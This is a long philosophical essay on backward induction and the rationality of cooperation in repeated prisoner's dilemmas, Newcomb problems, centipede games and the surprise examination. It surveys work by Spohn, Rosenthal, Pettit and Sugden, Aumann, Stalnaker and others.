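Spohn's first remedy, in *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, starts from the everyday case of a man invited to dinner in the country. He knows that by the end of the evening he will be drunk, will think little of the risk of an accident, and will want to drive home. He regards that later judgement as inferior to his sober one, so he takes a taxi there. Spohn concludes that rational agents rank the states of mind in which they may have to make decisions, and can judge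 a later choice from a better state of mind than the one they will be in when they make it.

Spohn applies this to the trap in the repeated Newcomb problem. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing on day 10 looks better by $979,000 the evening before, but two-boxing looks better by $1,000 in the morning. Spohn treats the morning valuation as inferior. An agent that understands how it is trapped should carry the evening valuation over into the morning by counting two-boxing as worse by an extra $980,000. It then one-boxes on day 10 because its revised values favor that act.

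The same revision would make cooperation the better act in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both understood the trap could expect each other to revise their values, so each could believe on day 1 that their later choices would be correlated. This belief does not have to rest on beliefs about still later rounds, which is why Spohn thought it would stop the backward induction.

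Spohn compared the effect of the agent's own insight to that of an outside authority that punishes defection. This comparison exposes a weakness, because earlier in the same paper he says that punishment avoids the dilemma without solving it, by changing the payoffs until no dilemma remains. An agent that fines itself $980,000 for two-boxing also changes the payoffs. It is also unclear why insight should have this effect, since, as Spohn concedes, someone may recognise that an addiction is bad for them and still want the drug. He later withdrew the proposal and wrote that he could no longer see how to work it out.

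### Spohn's second remedy: dependency equilibria

Spohn argued that cooperation can be rational even in a single round. To make this argument, he defined the dependency equilibrium, in which each player considers how the other is likely to act given its own act, and chooses an act with the highest expected payoff on that basis. In a Nash equilibrium, each player instead treats the other's strategy as fixed.

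Mutual cooperation meets this condition in the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 if the players' acts are closely enough connected. If both are certain to cooperate, each gets 3. Let *x* be the probability that the partner defects, given that the agent defects. Defecting then has an expected payoff of 5 − 4*x*, which is no more than 3 as long as *x* is at least one half. Since neither player ever defects in this equilibrium, Spohn defines *x* as the limit of its values over a series of cases in which defection is possible but rarer and rarer. Mutual defection is a dependency equilibrium too, as every Nash equilibrium is. Spohn chooses mutual cooperation because it is better for both players.

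So far this resembles evidential decision theory, and a causal decision theorist will ask what could connect the two acts. Spohn answers that a decision can come well before the act it controls. In the toxin puzzle, a decision at noon on the first day causes both the scanner's reading at midnight and the drinking the next day, so the agent does not influence the past by drinking.

Spohn reads Newcomb's problem in the same way. An agent facing the boxes can regard itself as carrying out a decision it made early enough for the predictor to observe. That decision caused the forecast, so even a causal decision theorist can count the million among its effects. This holds in the last round of a series as much as in the first. Backward induction then supports cooperation, because one-boxing is rational in the last round and therefore in each round before it. Spohn notes that the medical cases do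 not allow this reading, since nobody decides anything early enough to affect their genes.

Spohn accepts that the agent can still reconsider when it reaches the boxes, but argues that it cannot plan to, because if it expects to decide again later, it has not really decided now. How much willpower it needs to keep to its decision depends on the case. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he lacked the willpower to resist the Sirens, but leaving $1,000 on a table should take very little.

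This account explains commitment better than it explains the prisoner's dilemma. A predictor can study an agent's decision before filling a box, but two prisoners in separate cells have no such contact. Spohn supposes that the prisoners' decisions extend over time and influence each other, and he admits that without this influence, mutual defection is the only rational outcome. Standard descriptions of the dilemma rule this influence out. Spohn also says he is still somewhat uncertain about this part of the argument, and that he cannot insist on his reading even in Newcomb's problem, because nobody knows how the predictor works.

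### Perfect prediction equilibrium

In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) assume that all the players know in advance how the game will end, and that if it were going to end differently, they would have known that instead. The solution must then be an outcome that the players still bring about when they foresee it. The method applies to games in which players move in turn, see all earlier moves, and never value two outcomes equally.

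Their simplest example is a game of trust. Peter can refuse to deal with Mary, and both then get 0. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, for 1 each, or defect, which gives her 2 and him −1. By backward induction Mary would defect, so Peter refuses. Fourny and colleagues reason differently:

1. Suppose that the outcome were going to be that Peter trusts Mary and she defects. Peter would foresee a payoff of −1 and refuse, since refusing gives him 0. The outcome would prevent itself, so it cannot be the solution.
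2. Two outcomes remain. Peter gets 0 by refusing and 1 by trusting Mary, so he trusts her.
3. Mary has only one outcome left to choose, which is to cooperate. Each of them gets 1.

Mary is in the same position as the traveller who has reached the city, and she repays. She is physically able to defect, but she regards defecting as inconsistent with having been trusted in the first place. In a longer game, two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot of money or leave it for the other. If they reason by backward induction, the first player takes the pot at once, but if they reason as Mary does, both leave it until the end. Fourny and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they consider has exactly one equilibrium under this reasoning, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

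That guarantee does not make the result fair, or even cooperative. Hume's farmers, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, show what can go wrong. Peter's only alternative to trusting Mary was to end the game, but if the late farmer stays at home, his neighbour still has a choice to make. Applied to the late farmer's first move, the same rules give:

1. If he helps and his neighbour doesn't repay him, he gets 0. He would get at least 1 by staying at home, so this outcome is impossible.
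2. If neither helps, he gets 1. Helping can now only bring him 3, so this outcome is impossible too.
3. If both help, he gets 3. Staying at home can now only bring him 5, so this outcome is also impossible.
4. The one outcome left is that he stays at home and his neighbour helps him anyway. He gets 5 and the neighbour gets 0.

The neighbour would have got 1 under ordinary backward induction. Fourny and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium is not always an improvement for both players. Here it requires a farmer to work for someone who has just refused to help him, because refusing in return would contradict an earlier forecast. Few people would accept that as an account of rational choice, and a neighbour who stayed at home would show that the assumption of perfect foresight was false.

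Fourny and colleagues' method does avoid one awkward feature of backward induction, which depends on assumptions about how players would behave at points the game never reaches. To show that both players defect in round 1, backward induction relies on what they would do in round 10 after nine rounds of cooperation, even though its own conclusion implies that two rational players would never cooperate for nine rounds.

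## Does the foresight carry back through every round?

Critics of backward induction can accept that rational players defect in round 10 whatever has happened before and still deny that this gives anyone a reason to defect in round 1. The argument reaches round 1 only if each player foresees the last defection and counts on the other to foresee it in every earlier round. The critics doubt that players could keep this confidence after a move they were sure nobody would make.

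### Counting the layers

In this debate, a rational player makes the move with the highest expected score, given its beliefs. It defects in round 10 whatever it thinks of its partner, but in earlier rounds its choice also depends on what it expects of its partner.

| Round | What the agent must expect before it has reason to defect | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing about the partner | 0 |
| 9 | The partner will be rational in round 10 | 1 |
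| 8 | In round 9, the partner will be rational and will expect the agent to be rational in round 10 | 2 |
| 7 | In round 8, the partner will be rational and will expect of the agent everything in the row above | 3 |
| 1 | The same pattern, continued back to round 2 | 9 |

A hundred-round dilemma would need 99 layers of knowledge about the players' rationality. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality instead, which covers a game of any length. It means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

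The argument stops where the layers run out. An agent that is sure of only the first two has a reason to defect in rounds 8, 9 and 10, but in round 7 it can't rule out that the partner will reward cooperation in round 8. Small doubts also add up. If the agent were 95% sure of each layer and its doubts were independent, it would be only 63% sure of all nine.

People may hesitate to rely on someone else's rationality even one step ahead. In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, the economist Rosenthal (1981) described a choice between a certain sum and a gamble on another person. If the first player gambles, the second decides whether both get nothing or the first gets $1 million and the second gets $1. A second player who prefers a dollar to nothing will choose the second option. Rosenthal told people that the second player was very sensible and that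 neither player would ever learn who the other was. Most of those he asked would still have accepted less than $1 million for certain instead of gambling. He concluded that when the stakes are high enough, people do not treat other people's rationality as absolutely dependable.

### Rosenthal's centipede game

The same article introduced the centipede game, which philosophers and economists now use to test backward induction. Two players take turns to stop or continue. Continuing makes more money available, but if the other player stops at the next move, the player who continued gets slightly less than they would have by stopping. Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, use a version with three moves, in which Ann makes the first and third and Bob makes the second.

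| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ann continues, Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both continue, Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 5 |

At move 3, Ann gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so she stops. Bob foresees this at move 2, where stopping gives him 3 and continuing would give him 2, so he stops too. Ann foresees that at move 1, so she stops and takes 2 instead of 1. Bob gets nothing. Both players would have been better off if each had continued once.

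The players take turns, so each player's best move depends on what they expect the other to do next. If Bob thinks that Ann will continue at move 3 with probability *q*, continuing is worth 2 + 3*q* to him, which is more than the 3 he gets by stopping if *q* is above one third. Ann does better to continue at move 1 if she thinks the probability that Bob will continue at move 2 is above one third.

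Rosenthal thought that players should attach such probabilities to every later move and then reason backwards as usual. In his own, longer centipede, he supposed that players sometimes make the worse choice, and do so more often when they have less to lose by it. At the last move, the player continues by mistake 10% of the time. The player one move earlier therefore has less to lose by continuing, and does so 22% of the time. One move before that, the chance is about 36%, and it reaches 100% before the calculation gets back to the start. Rosenthal admitted that his formula was hard to believe in detail. But it shows that, under backward reasoning, a chance of a mistake at the last move can make continuing more and more likely at earlier moves, until it becomes the better choice.

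### A move that rational players never make

The main objection to backward induction concerns players who, unlike Rosenthal's, have no doubts at the outset. Suppose Ann and Bob start with a common belief in each other's rationality, and Ann continues anyway. Bob must then choose after a move that, according to the argument, a rational Ann would not make. Rosenthal had already asked whether a player in Bob's position should ignore the evidence of that move.

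In *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999), John Broome and Wlodek Rabinowicz list what Bob might come to suspect. Ann may be irrational, or she may be rational but doubt that Bob is rational or that he believes she is. There may also be a mistake further up the chain of beliefs. Pacuit and Roy, in lecture slides on a similar game, point out that under any such explanation, rationality is no longer common knowledge. If Bob's explanation gives Ann more than a one-third chance of continuing again, he should continue. And if Ann expects him to react this way, she had a good reason to continue in the first place.

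Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, traces the criticism to the late 1980s, when Binmore, Reny, Bicchieri, and Pettit and Sugden found the assumptions behind backward induction implausible or even incoherent. Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily follow the backward-induction path after someone has departed from it. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he writes that he believes this claim is now generally accepted. Philip Reny questioned whether common knowledge of rationality is possible throughout such a game. If Ann continues, Bob must give up at least one of his initial beliefs, so the players cannot keep their common belief in rationality at every point the rules allow them to reach.

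Cristina Bicchieri argued that backward induction can succeed when players have only the layers of knowledge it needs, but fail when they have more. In the three-move game, Bob only needs to expect that Ann will be rational at move 3 to stop at move 2. If he has no view about what Ann expects of him, her decision to continue at move 1 doesn't make him doubt that she is rational, because she may have hoped that he would continue too. He still expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2. But if he also knows that she knew he would stop, he can no longer explain her move without doubting that she is rational.

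*A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994) reaches a related result for games in which a separate agent makes each decision. The minimal sufficient condition is that each player knows the players are rational at later moves, and no player has to know that they were rational at earlier ones.

### Pettit and Sugden's argument

Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, applied the objection to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For the ten-round game, their case runs roughly as follows:

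1. Before round 1, both players are rational and have a common belief in each other's rationality.
2. To prove that the agent should defect in round 1, backward induction has to show that cooperating there could not bring it any cooperation later. The partner must therefore defect in rounds 2 to 10 even if the agent cooperates in round 1.
3. The induction derives those later defections from the common belief in rationality. So it assumes that the players would still hold this belief in round 2, whatever the agent did in round 1.
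4. If the induction is sound, a rational agent with these beliefs never cooperates in round 1. A partner who saw it cooperate would have to give up part of the common belief.
5. Rationality does not dictate which part the partner gives up. It might decide, for example, that the agent is playing tit for tat, and then it would do best to cooperate for most of the remaining rounds.
6. The agent therefore cannot rule out that cooperating in round 1 would bring cooperation later. If it thinks this likely enough, it should cooperate.

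Cooperating in round 1 can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to persuade the partner to cooperate later. Suppose the partner defects in round 1, in line with backward induction, and the agent plays tit for tat, except that it always defects in round 10. If the partner keeps defecting, the agent gets 0 in round 1 and 1 in every later round, for a total of 9 points, 1 fewer than it would get by defecting throughout. If the agent's unexpected cooperation in round 1 persuades the partner to cooperate in rounds 2 to 9, the agent gets 5 points in round 2, 3 in each of the next seven rounds and 1 in round 10, for a total of 27. Cooperating in round 1 is therefore worthwhile if the chance of persuading the partner is more than 1 in 18, or about 6%.

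The partner would have good reason to respond if it really took the agent for a tit-for-tat player. Over the last nine rounds, it could expect 26 points by cooperating through round 9 and defecting in round 10, compared with 9 points by defecting every time.

But the partner could also decide that the agent is a fool who will go on cooperating with a defector, and would then keep defecting. Step 5 does not rule this out either. The argument shows that a common belief in rationality before round 1 does not force the players to defect, but not that they ought to cooperate.

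Pettit and Sugden's players also differ from those in economists' reputation models, where each player suspects from the start that the other may be committed to cooperating. In Pettit and Sugden's argument, this suspicion arises only after a move to which both players had assigned zero probability.

### When nobody moves twice

Bob's surprise matters because the person who surprised him will move again. Asheim and Brunnschweiler change this by giving the third move to another player, here called Carol, who has the same payoffs as Ann. Carol gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so Bob expects her to stop. If Ann unexpectedly continues, Bob may conclude that she is irrational, but he has learned nothing about Carol, so he stops. Ann can work this out, so she stops at move 1.

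This reply works only if Bob treats Ann's and Carol's behaviour as independent. If he thought they had read the same flawed book on game theory, Ann's move would be evidence about Carol's. Given independence, the objection applies only to games in which someone moves more than once. These include the ten-round dilemma, where both players do so, and the case of an agent that faces the boxes for ten days.

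Asheim and Brunnschweiler note that Reinhard Selten secured the backward-induction result by analysing each decision as if a separate agent made it. An unexpected move is then an isolated slip. If Ann slips 1% of the time, and one slip does not make another more likely, Bob sees a 1% chance that she will continue at move 3. This is far below one third, so he stops.

A single odd move may well be a slip, but a long run of them is harder to explain that way. The ten-round proof has to deal with such runs, because its round 9 step involves what the players would expect after eight rounds of mutual cooperation. If slips happen at a rate of 1% per round, the chance that a partner cooperated eight times by accident is one in ten quadrillion. Almost any other explanation would be more likely, including one on which the partner is about to cooperate again.

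### Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's reply

The game theorist Robert Aumann gave the best-known defence of backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), which proves that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play follows the backward-induction path. In such a game, players move in turn and see all earlier moves. The proof therefore covers the centipede but not the ten-round dilemma, whose players move simultaneously within each round.

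The theorem depends on a condition that Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, calls substantive rationality. This means that each player would act rationally at every point where it might have to move, including points it knows the game will never reach. Ann and Bob must have common knowledge of this before the game starts. In the 1995 theorem, whether Bob's choice at move 2 would be rational depends on what he knows at the start. He knows then that Ann would stop at move 3, and the theorem does not account for anything he might learn from her unexpected first move.

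Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher, proved a seemingly opposite theorem, that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply the backward-induction solution. Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, explains how both men could be right. They interpret differently the statement that a player would be rational if it reached a certain point. A short game of the kind Stalnaker had in mind shows the difference. Ann and Bob again move in the order Ann, Bob, Ann, but this time they always receive equal amounts.

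| | Each player gets |
|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 |
| Ann continues, Bob stops at move 2 | 1 |
| Both continue, Ann stops at move 3 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 |

By backward induction, nobody stops and each gets 3. But suppose Ann stops at move 1 because she knows Bob would stop at move 2. Bob would stop because her continuing would surprise him, and he would then think it more than two-thirds likely that she would do something equally foolish at move 3. In fact, she would act sensibly there. On Stalnaker's reading, each would be rational at every move, given what they would believe if they got there, and they can both know this, yet they end up with 2 each.

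Aumann's reading does not let Bob's opinion of Ann change in this way. Even when he imagines her continuing unexpectedly, he still knows that she would continue at move 3, so he would continue too. Stalnaker's reading seems closer to how people learn from surprises, but it does not always favour cooperation. In this game, Bob's readiness to think badly of Ann stops them from getting 3 each.

### What the players have to know

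In his 1998 paper, Aumann avoids the dispute for the centipede by requiring only material rationality, which means acting rationally at the points the game actually reaches. Suppose the players' common knowledge allowed the game to reach move 3 but no further. Bob would then know at move 2 that Ann would stop at move 3, so he would do better to stop first. That rules out move 3. The same reasoning rules out move 2, so Ann stops at move 1. Aumann points out that he is making no claim about how anyone would play after a move that does not happen.

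A similar proof works for the ten-round dilemma. It adapts the earlier argument about Nash equilibria, in which whoever cooperates last would do better to defect from that round on. If the players had common knowledge that no one would cooperate after round 7, a player about to cooperate in round 7 would know that defecting from then on was better, so a rational player would defect in round 7. The same reasoning applies to any earlier round.

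Both proofs use knowledge in a strict sense, in which nobody can know something false. Aumann allows players to be rational in a world of probabilities, but he insists that knowledge means absolute certainty, not just belief with probability 1. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, by Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul, makes the same distinction.

In the first centipede, this difference changes the result. Suppose Bob begins fully convinced that Ann will stop at move 1, because he thinks she expects him to stop at move 2. Ann, however, is convinced that Bob would continue if she surprised him, so she continues. Bob revises his opinion of her, decides that she may well continue again, and continues himself. Ann then stops at move 3 and collects 4. Both acted rationally on their beliefs, and each began by believing the other was rational. But Bob did not know that Ann was rational, because he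 was wrong about what she expected.

Pettit and Sugden's objection therefore holds for players who only believe in each other's rationality, however firmly, but not for players who know of it in Aumann's sense, because then the surprising move cannot occur. It is doubtful that any two players could have such knowledge. A player can read the payoff table, but it usually has to infer what its partner believes, and it may infer wrongly.

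### Which beliefs survive a surprise

Several philosophers have tried to rebuild the argument for players who have beliefs and can revise them. Broome and Rabinowicz accept that it is dubious to assume that belief in rationality would last however the game went. They assume only that the players share it at the start and keep it as long as nobody makes an irrational move. In the first centipede, the argument then takes the form of a refutation:

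1. Suppose that it would be rational for Ann to continue at move 1. Her doing so would give Bob no reason to doubt her, and the common belief would last until move 2.
2. If it were also rational for Bob to continue, the belief would last until move 3, where Ann would stop. Bob would expect that and would do better by stopping. So it is not rational for him to continue.
3. Ann can foresee that Bob would stop. Continuing would give her 1 and stopping gives her 2, so it is not rational for her to continue after all.

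A critic can accept every step of the proof and still ask why continuing is a bad choice for Ann. If continuing is irrational, Bob may lose his confidence that she is rational when she does it, and the proof no longer shows how he would respond. Ann should stop only if she thinks the chance that he would continue is at most one third. The assumptions about rational play don't seem to justify that limit, because it concerns how Bob would treat someone he took to be irrational. If he were likely to continue too, continuing would be rational for Ann, which would contradict the conclusion. The assumptions are consistent only if Bob is disposed to stop after an irrational move, so they contain a hidden premise about how people treat those they consider irrational.

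*Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) weakens the assumption in another way. The traditional argument requires players to believe that they will be rational in later rounds, which Pettit and Sugden considered unjustified. The reconstruction requires only that they do not believe that they will be irrational, so they may presume rationality until they have grounds to stop. This presumption helps before round 1, when neither player has done anything odd. It is less clear how much it helps in the imagined rounds after an unexplained act of cooperation, because that act might give a player grounds to withdraw it.

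Baltag, Smets and Zvesper (2009), in *Keep "hoping" for rationality*, count a player as rational at each point in the game if they choose well among the moves still ahead, so someone who has just blundered can become rational again. If Bob's belief in this forward-looking rationality is stable, meaning that nothing Ann does can remove it, he can think she was foolish at move 1 and still trust her to stop at move 3. Backward induction then holds under a condition that is weaker than Aumann's and compatible with Stalnaker's criticism. But the players must keep believing in each other's future rationality whatever happens, and a rational person might sometimes have good reason to abandon that belief.

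Sobel had already defended the argument in 1993 by restating its premises. He thought the critics read them as claims about how the players actually behave and what they actually believe. He proposed reading them as claims about what would be true in any circumstances, so that the players would be rational and well informed in every round, even if they had somehow cooperated in all the earlier ones. Such players would expect defection after any history of play. Sobel stressed that this had limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players. His defence saves the proof by assuming the resilience that Pettit and Sugden said the players need not have.

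### The surprise examination

A schoolroom puzzle uses much the same reasoning. A teacher announces an exam on one day next week, Monday to Friday, and says the pupils will not know the evening before that it is coming. One pupil works backwards. The exam can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening only Friday would be left and everyone would expect it. With Friday ruled out, everyone would know by Wednesday evening that a exam still to come must be on Thursday, so Thursday is impossible too. The pupil eliminates the other days in the same way and concludes that there will be no exam. The teacher holds it on Wednesday, and the pupil is surprised.

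Bovens (1997), in *The backward induction argument for the finite iterated prisoner's dilemma*, compares the two puzzles. Priest (2000), in *The Logic of Backwards Inductions*, also treats them as uses of one form of argument, which he considers problematic in at least some cases. The two arguments share a weakness. The pupil assumes that he would still trust the teacher on Thursday evening if there had been no examination by then. But the announcement would then look false, since the teacher could no longer both hold the examination and make it a surprise. If the pupil began to doubt that there would be an examination at all, one on Friday could surprise him. His trust in the announcement is open to doubt in the same way as Bob's trust in Ann after she continues.

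The surprise examination differs from the dilemma at the first step of the reasoning. Whether a Friday examination would be a surprise depends on what the pupil believes, which his own reasoning can change, so he may be wrong to rule out even the last day. In the dilemma, the payoff table alone determines whether defection pays in round 10. A player who cares only about its own points is therefore right to defect in that round, and the doubts about the dilemma concern the earlier rounds.

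The two arguments also affect the people who believe them differently. The pupil's conclusion leaves him unprepared, which helps make the teacher's announcement true. Two players who accept backward induction both defect in every round, as each expected, so they will see no sign of a mistake in their game, even if one of them could have done better by trying something else.

### A predictor that reads the agent directly

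In the ten-day Newcomb problem, an anticipating predictor examines how the agent decides, so it doesn't need nine layers of inference about what the agent thinks the predictor thinks. The agent needs only to know that the forecasts are reliable and to foresee its own later choices. On day 1 it must still foresee how it will reason on each of the other nine days, but it doesn't have to foresee anyone else's reasoning.

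The predictor also has less to learn from a surprising choice than Bob did, since Bob had to judge Ann by her moves. If the predictor can inspect the agent each morning, it does not need to treat yesterday's choice as evidence, so the agent cannot mislead it by one-boxing once out of character.

The argument still depends on an event that never happens. On day 9, the agent refuses to one-box because the box on day 10 would be empty anyway. By the same argument the agent always two-boxes, so no day 10 ever follows a day on which it one-boxed. What would the predictor forecast if one did? Two answers seem possible:

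- One-boxing on day 9 would be an isolated lapse. On the morning of day 10 the predictor would find an agent that was about to two-box, and it would leave the box empty.
- The agent would have one-boxed because it decided in a different way, and it would still decide in that way on day 10. The predictor would notice this and fill the box.

The first answer is less obvious than it looks, because the predictor is infallible. The predictor would also have had to foresee the one-boxing on day 9, and so would have found something in the agent that was going to cause that choice. To imagine the lapse, we have to suppose that this cause disappears overnight.

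Fourny and colleagues see a general problem here for the standard theory. It makes assumptions about what a player would do at points that the game never reaches, but a player at such a point cannot know the game's full solution, because that solution implies that she is not there. Their perfect prediction equilibrium avoids the problem because it makes no assumptions about such points.

Causal decision theorists can answer without settling which story is more natural, because they consider only what the choice on day 9 would cause. If one-boxing would only be a sign that the agent had been different all along, the agent has no reason to one-box. It does have a reason if one-boxing might change it, perhaps by starting a habit that lasts until day 10. The agent would then give up $1,000 on day 9 for a chance of getting $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 the next day, and a chance of just over 0.1%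 would be enough. So it has to be about 99.9% sure that one-boxing would not change it in this way before it can follow backward induction on day 9.

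## When the end or the partner is uncertain

Backward induction requires each player to know which round is the last and to be sure that the other wants only points for itself. People rarely have this knowledge. If a player doubts either of these things, cooperating now may still lead the other to cooperate later. How much doubt is needed to make cooperation worthwhile depends on the payoffs and on what the player doubts.

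### How likely another round has to be

Suppose that after every round there is the same chance, *p*, of another one. The partner cooperates until the agent defects, and then defects for good. By defecting, the agent gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is one when *p* is 50%, so cooperation is at least as good as defection when *p* is 50% or higher.

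| Chance of another round | Average length of the game | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 rounds | 4 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 2 rounds | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 4 rounds | 12 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 rounds | 30 | 14 |

The same reasoning works for other payoffs. Cooperation is worthwhile if the loss per later round, times *p*/(1 − *p*), is at least the gain from defecting now. Rearranged, this gives:

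- Least chance of another round = gain from defecting ÷ (lone defector's payoff − mutual defection payoff)

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 50%. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing gains $1,000, and a two-boxer gets $1,000,000 more when the box is full than when it is empty, so the minimum chance is 0.1%. This assumes that the predictor reads the agent's record and never fills the box again after the agent has two-boxed. An agent facing that predictor should take one box even if it is 99.8% sure that it will never see the boxes again, because the remaining 0.2% is above the minimum.

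At 90%, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and the totals of 30 and 14 match those in the ten-round game of known length. But in the known game, an agent could do better than 30 by waiting until round 10 to defect. No round offers that opportunity in the open-ended game, because the expected number of rounds left is always the same as in round 1. Two players can therefore cooperate in an open-ended game that lasts only two rounds on average, although backward induction rules out cooperation in a game of exactly a hundred rounds.

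Cooperation with a more forgiving partner requires a higher chance of another round. Against tit for tat, the agent can defect once, cooperate in the next round while the partner retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. It gets 5 and 0 points in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3, so it keeps cooperating only if the chance of another round is at least two thirds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that *p* can also stand for how much less a player values each later round than the one before it, since the mathematics is nearly the same. Treating *p* as a probability may explain why people are more courteous in villages than in big cities, and why customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

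Constant defection is still an equilibrium, however likely another round is. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 in every round and doesn't change what the partner does later. An uncertain end therefore makes cooperation reasonable only for players who already expect it of each other.

### When everyone knows an upper limit

Game theorists commonly avoid unwinding by assuming that players don't know when the game will end. Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris give the usual explanation in *Time Flies*, that there can always be one more period. Spohn found this implausible for real people. A constant chance of another round gives every number of rounds some probability, but people are sure that they will play the prisoner's dilemma at most, say, a million times in their lives. Spohn argued that this certainty makes the game finite again.

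Gregory Kavka argued in 1983 that backward induction needs only a commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds, not a known last round. If the players reached that limit, they would know that the round was the last, so backward induction can start from there. John Carroll gave the idea a more mathematical form in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1987), and concluded that cooperative equilibria do not arise in games that are finite but of indefinite length.

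A known limit on the number of rounds can remove the reason to cooperate even when the players are extremely unlikely to reach it. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, but both players know that the game will stop after round 1,000,000 if it gets that far. The chance of getting that far is less than 1 in 10^45,000. Without the limit, the players could cooperate and average 30 points each. With it, they defect in every round by backward induction and average 10.

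Two approaches avoid this result by weakening the assumption that players are perfectly rational. Roy Radner showed that if players settle for a plan close enough to the best available, cooperating in all but the last few rounds of a long game can be an equilibrium. Abraham Neyman restricted players to strategies too simple to count the rounds of a long game, and found that they could also cooperate in equilibrium.

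The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the usual models fit cases where players know only an upper limit on the number of rounds. For example, a shopkeeper can make at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years, so the shopkeeper and a customer can be sure they will do business fewer than a trillion times. In the usual models, however, players know from the start the chance of another round at every stage, so if that chance ever falls to zero, they know exactly when. To fit these models, the shopkeeper and the customer would have to know today the date and hour of their last possible sale, but they know only a very generous limit.

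Neal Becker and Ann Cudd pointed out that the argument for defection does not need an upper limit on the number of rounds. It also works if the chance of another round becomes small and stays small, and the players know that it will. For example, the chance could be 90% after each of rounds 1 to 6 and 10% after every later round, in which case the game could in principle go on for ever.

1. From round 7 on, a player can expect only about 0.11 later rounds. The most that a later round could bring is 5 points instead of 1, so the prospect of a reward is worth at most 0.44 points.
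2. Cooperating costs at least 1 point, since defecting pays 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. Both players therefore defect from round 7 on, whatever has happened before.
3. In round 6 another round is very likely, but both players will defect in it anyway. Cooperating cannot change that, so they defect in round 6, and the unwinding continues to round 1.

Cooperation is certain to unwind to round 1 if, from some round on, the chance of another round stays below 20%. Even the best possible future is then worth less than the 1 point or more that a player gives up by cooperating. A chance that stays below 50% rules out mutual cooperation from that point on, but it does not guarantee that cooperation unwinds to round 1. Mutual cooperation fails because the players together can get at most 4 points more per round than they would by both defecting, and they expect less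 than one further round, which is too little to offset the 2 points each would gain by defecting now. But they might still take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. If defecting out of turn ends this arrangement for good, the player whose turn it is to get 0 will accept it as long as the chance of another round is at least 25%. The arrangement could therefore serve as a reward for cooperating earlier.

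In the shop, this argument requires stronger assumptions about the two people than an upper limit does. Each must work out the day from which further business is too unlikely to matter, and believe that the other has done so too and expects the same of them. They must also still trust the calculation when that day comes. A customer who is still shopping there long after the date by which she was almost certain she would have moved away has evidence that she misjudged how long she would stay, and she may now expect more future visits than she did at the start.

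Players who can choose how much to cooperate can sometimes sustain some cooperation even when the chance of another round falls towards zero. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied games in which the chance of continuing falls in this way. For an important class of these games, they found exactly how it must fall for the players to have any equilibrium other than repeating what they would do in a single round.

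Suppose that when one player does a favour of size *x*, the recipient gains *x* and the giver loses *x*². If the chance of another round after round 100 is 1%, two players might do each other favours of size 0.004 in round 100. Each giver loses 0.000016, but withholding the favour would forfeit a 1% chance of a net gain of nearly 0.004 in round 101. That chance is worth about 0.00004, so the favour is still worth doing. In the ordinary dilemma, the players cannot shrink their cooperation this way, because defecting always gains at least 1 point.

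### Deadlines that only one player knows

Spohn's objection concerns what the players know in common rather than what each one knows. Two people may each be sure that their dealings will stop by a certain date without this being common knowledge. The difference matters even if both dates are close.

Suppose two business partners each privately know the last round in which they can take part. The partnership ends at the earlier of these two deadlines, which are always one round apart. Each partner thinks the other's deadline is equally likely to be one round earlier or one round later than their own. Each plans to cooperate until their own deadline and defect in that round. If either defects before their own deadline, the other will defect in every later round.

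Consider the partner whose deadline is round 10. In that round they have nothing to lose, so they defect. In round 9, they have these prospects:

| | Other's deadline is round 9 | Other's deadline is round 11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in round 9 | 0 | 3, then 5 | 4 |
| Defect in round 9 | 1 | 5, then 1 | 3.5 |

Cooperating is better because the other partner may have the later deadline. If so, they will still cooperate in round 10, and the partner who knows the end has come can gain by defecting. In round 8, cooperation is worth 7 points and defection 6.5, and the difference is larger in earlier rounds. A partner with any other deadline faces the same comparison, so neither gains by departing from the plan.

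If the deadlines are rounds 10 and 11, the partner with the earlier deadline is sure that the game will end by round 10, but is sure only that the other knows it will end by round 11. Each further layer of knowledge about knowledge adds a round, so no limit is common knowledge. If it were common knowledge that nobody could have a deadline after round 1,000,000, cooperation would unravel backward from that round. But a partner with a deadline in round 10 would have to apply that argument through nearly a million imagined partners, each with a slightly later deadline than the last.

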